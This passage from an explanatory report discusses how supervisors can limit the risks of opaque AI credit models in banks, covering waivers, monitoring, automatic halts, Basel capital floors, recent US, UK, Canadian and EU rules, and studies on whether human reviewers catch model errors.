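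Drug testing has failed in much the same way when it left out people who later took the drug. A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It seemed very safe for adults, and doctors gave it to pregnant women, although nobody had properly tested its effects on unborn children. It severely harmed an estimated 10,000 babies or more.

Drug regulators approve a medicine for particular uses and require warnings about patients for whom it is unsafe or untested. A financial supervisor could similarly approve a model only for unemployment between 3.5% and 5.5%. But a doctor can withhold a drug from a pregnant patient, whereas a bank cannot keep its existing borrowers out of a recession. If the bank used the model to make five-year loans, many will still be on its books when unemployment rises above 5.5%.

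A supervisor could reasonably accept an unexplained model for detecting card fraud mainly on its record. A large bank sees many cases of fraud every week, and customers usually report fraudulent transactions within a month or two. Criminals change their methods, but the bank soon has data on the new ones. Each error costs fairly little, and the bank can replace the model quickly. The supervisor has much less reason to accept a model of mortgage losses on its record, because the outcomes that matter most are rare, arrive late and affect many loans at once.

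Neither argument settles how such a model will perform in a severe recession. The supervisor can instead limit how much the bank depends on the model, so that the bank survives if the model is wrong.

### Waivers and their price

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, propose a compromise in which authorities would set the required standard of explanation according to the damage a model could do. A bank might need to explain little about a model that sorts internal documents, but much more about one that approves loans.

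Under existing rules, complexity raises a model's risk rating, and a higher rating brings stricter requirements, so the models that are hardest to explain must meet the strictest explanation requirements. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let authorities waive part of these requirements if a complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, the gap in explanation is limited, and the bank adopts extra safeguards. As a first step, they suggest that developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in scenarios with very different inputs.

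The condition about performance is hard to check because a lender can measure what a model saves in ordinary years but, even with scenario tests, can only guess what its mistakes would cost in a severe recession. Suppose a small-business lender's opaque model picks better borrowers than a simple formula and saves £2 million in an ordinary year. If one year in 20 brings a severe recession, the model saves £38 million over the other 19. If its mistakes in the recession cost an extra £30 million, the lender is £8 million better off over the 20 years. If they cost an extra £50 million, it is £12 million worse off.

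A supervisor could instead ask the lender to calculate what recession cost would cancel out the benefit, here £38 million, and then judge whether a cost that large is plausible. She might refuse the waiver even if it is implausible, because a lender that saves £38 million over 19 years and pays most of it out in dividends could still fail when it loses £30 million in the twentieth.

### Monitoring, automatic halts and withdrawal

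Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose safeguards that include frequent tests of whether a model gives consistent results, some run by outsiders. These tests could detect a language model that rates the same accounts differently from one day to the next. Model B, the tree ensemble from the earlier example, would pass easily because it predicts 5.5% defaults whenever unemployment is high.

Supervisors also want banks to monitor a model's outputs continually. How quickly a bank can detect an error depends on how many defaults it normally sees. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans and its model predicts that 3% will default in a year, or about 25 a month. Chance alone typically moves the monthly figure by about five. If the true rate doubles, the bank will see about 50 defaults a month and should notice at once. But it counts a borrower as in default only after three months of missed payments, so the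 warning comes three months late. The bank could get an earlier warning by tracking first missed payments.

Monitoring is much less useful for loans that rarely default. A bank with 500 large corporate borrowers and a predicted default rate of 0.5% expects 2.5 defaults a year. If the true rate doubles, it should expect five, but even with no change in the rate it would see five or more in about 11% of years. The bank could need several years of data to be confident that the model was wrong. In its 2017 reforms, the Basel Committee removed banks' most advanced modelling options for loans to large companies and other banks, partly because such loans are hard to model reliably.

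Automatic halts, or circuit breakers, stop a model in extreme or unexpected conditions without waiting for defaults. For example, the lender could set its software to stop using model B once unemployment exceeds 5.5%. Like any check on inputs, such a halt would miss the jump in interest rates from the earlier example. The lender would also need another way to make decisions, because if it stopped lending, it would cut off firms that depend on it just as a recession began.

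Halts are most valuable when losses build up within minutes. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software was a conventional program, not an opaque AI model, but the firm had no adequate way to stop it quickly. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly. A bank that plans to withdraw a model in an emergency therefore needs to practise this.

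Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would require banks to be ready to stop using high-impact models as soon as they find a relevant flaw. Withdrawing a default-prediction model prevents further bad loans, but it does nothing about those the bank has already made. If the bank lends £50 million a month using the model and takes six months to find the flaw, it will already have made £300 million of loans.

### Capital floors

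A capital floor limits the effect of a model's errors on how much capital a bank must hold. Banks that use their own models also have to calculate their risk-weighted assets by the standard method, which assigns fixed weights to broad classes of loans. Under the Basel output floor, the total that determines a bank's capital cannot fall below 72.5% of the standard total:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the models' total) and (0.725 × the standard total)

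Suppose the standard method gives 100 and the bank's models give 50. The floor is 72.5, so the bank must use that instead of 50. With a requirement of 8%, it needs capital of 5.8 rather than 4.0. The standard method alone would require 8.0. The European Union is introducing the floor gradually. Its rate for 2026 is 55%, so the bank would need capital of 4.4 that year.

The floor protects against a model that greatly underestimates risk. If the bank's models gave 20 instead of 50, it would still need capital of 5.8. The floor also gives banks less reason to choose a model for its low figures. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest setting a stricter floor for complex AI models, or allowing them only for certain kinds of loan. With a floor of 85%, for example, the bank would need capital of 6.8.

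But the floor does not ensure that the bank has enough capital. Suppose the lender with £1 billion of small-business loans holds exactly the required amount. If the standard weight on those loans is 100%, the standard method requires £80 million. If the lender's models halve that figure, the floor raises its capital from £40 million to £58 million. Ignoring earnings and other buffers, the floor prevents the lender from failing only if losses fall between £40 million and £58 million. Model A predicts losses of £91 million at 10% unemployment, which would exceed even the standard requirement.

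The floor can also fail to limit a bad model because it applies to the bank's total. Suppose the bank has a second portfolio, also with a standard figure of 100, and uses the standard method for it. The standard total is then 200 and the floor is 145. The bank's own total is 50 + 100 = 150, so the floor has no effect, and the opaque model still halves the capital for the first portfolio. A supervisor who wanted to limit a particular model would need a separate floor for it.

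The floor also does not correct the bank's interest rates, lending decisions or provisions. Among loans with the same standard weight, the bank may even choose the riskiest because they pay the most.

A floor, however, makes it easier to withdraw a capital model. A bank that stops using its model must still calculate its risk-weighted assets, and the obvious replacement is the standard method. In the example, switching methods would raise the requirement from 5.8 to 8.0, or by 38%, with the floor, instead of doubling it from 4.0 to 8.0. A supervisor might still hesitate to order the switch in a recession, because 38% is a large increase for a bank to meet.

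### American rules since April 2026

Since Pérez-Cruz and colleagues published their proposal in 2025, US rules have moved away from detailed requirements. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, on 17 April, jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement about models that detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a handbook for examiners. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the handbook's 2021 edition as an example of good practice because it directed examiners to consider whether a model's explainability was appropriate to its use.

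The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The equivalent figure for the old guidance was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models.

The guidance is not binding, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The old guidance was not binding either, but Orrick notes complaints that examiners had applied it more strictly than the agencies intended. The new text puts less emphasis on keeping validators separate from developers. In urgent cases, it allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on its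 use.

Banks can show that an opaque model is conceptually sound without fully explaining it. For some models, the agencies consider it more practical to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" than to evaluate the theory. This concession is sensible for a model with thousands of parameters. But benchmarking helps predict how a model will behave in a crisis only if the bank also compares the models under crisis conditions.

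SR 26-2 covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance could therefore cover only part of a lending decision. If a language model reads a firm's accounts and passes a rating to a default model, the guidance covers the default model but not the language model. The agencies still expect banks to apply suitable controls to tools the guidance doesn't cover.

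Critics wanted the agencies' guidance to cover such systems. Pape (2026) reported in September, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, that state attorneys general had urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. In a speech on 1 May, Bowman defended the exclusion but said the agencies should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

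In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so by early December. They made a similar request with two other regulators in March 2021, according to Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

The OCC has since partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework issued on 4 November for examiners who assess generative and agentic AI. The title is misleading, because under a recent executive order "super intelligence" covers the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests judging a system by the consequences of its failure and the amount of human oversight, not by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than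 an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Banks may document and test how they would detect a failure in a high-consequence system, suspend the system and continue with a fallback, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). These steps resemble the safeguards that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, but the OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks.

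Smaller banks may hear more about AI from state examiners. States supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published AI questions and risk tiers for examiners in September (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). By June, federal examiners had also begun asking about AI in routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). Banks therefore face more questions about AI than the change in written guidance suggests.

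Rules on suppliers are also changing. In November the agencies gave the public more time to comment on proposed guidance about third-party risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). The guidance could matter more for language models than SR 26-2 does, since most banks buy these models from suppliers.

### Rules in Britain, Canada and the European Union

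Other authorities have kept more explicit expectations about whether people can understand a model.

| Rules | Main firms covered | Status | Position on explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Non-binding guidance | For some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than evaluating theory |
| UK: SS1/23 | Banks with permission to use internal models for capital | Supervisory expectations | Lack of explainability adds to a model's complexity rating |
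| Canada: E-23 | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Guideline, effective May 2027 | The 2023 draft asked validators to check that relevant people could understand the model |
| EU: capital rules | Banks that use internal models for capital | Law, with prior approval of models | Estimates must be plausible and intuitive |

The PRA's model risk principles (SS1/23) took effect in May 2024. The PRA expects banks to explain a model's merits and limitations to the people who use it, and to make a senior manager accountable for managing model risk. If a model performs poorly, the bank should adjust the model's outputs or restrict its use. The principles also allow temporary exceptions if the bank has a formal process for approving them. A British bank could therefore adopt much of the compromise that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose without any change to the principles.

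Canada's banking and insurance supervisor published the final version of E-23 in September 2025. It covers AI explicitly and applies to insurers as well as banks, whereas SS1/23 and SR 26-2 apply only to banks.

EU supervisors have the most direct control over opaque capital models, because a bank cannot use an internal model for capital until its supervisor approves it. Material changes also need approval, which makes it difficult to use a model that refits itself every night. In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. The ECB expects banks to be able to explain machine learning models adequately and to justify their complexity by their performance. This test is close to the one Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose for a waiver, and it has the same weakness in a crisis.

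### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Most of these rules and proposals rely partly on people to notice when a model is wrong. The OCC's framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. The EU's data protection regulation also generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by a machine.

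Evidence from other fields suggests that reviewers often miss a model's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong.

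Making the model readable does not necessarily solve this problem. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked predicted its outputs better but were worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. The participants were members of the public rather than property experts, so professional reviewers might do better.

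Reviewers seem to do best when they have information the model lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child-welfare system to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. Besides the score, they had information from the calls they were screening. Similarly, a loan officer who has visited a struggling shop may catch an error she could not have found by rereading the model's inputs.

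Even a reviewer who catches many errors can make decisions worse overall. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of these errors but also overturns 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds 198 new errors and leaves 248 wrong decisions instead of 100. To do more good than harm, she would have to overturn fewer than 50 of the correct decisions, or about 0.5%. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone.

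Reviewing individual loans is especially unlikely to reveal the kind of error that matters most in a crisis. If a model predicts a default rate of 3% when it should predict 6%, the error cannot be detected from any single loan. A reviewer is more likely to find it by comparing the whole portfolio with data from a previous recession.

Human review may also become impractical just when a lender most needs it. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors wants AI systems to fail safely or pass cases to people in unexpected conditions. A lender whose software normally sends 5% of 10,000 weekly applications to reviewers, who spend 20 minutes on each, needs about five full-time reviewers. If a recession makes every application unfamiliar to the software, the lender needs about 95. A lender that has not planned for this will have to rush the reviews, suspend much of its lending or go back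 to the model it no longer trusts.

Some regulators now doubt that having a person approve each output is a good safeguard. Executives at the Bank of England and the FSB have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). An accountable manager has a reason to limit what a model can do, pay for proper testing and prepare a fallback. But accountability only works if the manager has evidence that the model may be wrong and the authority to stop it, even when that would cost the bank money.
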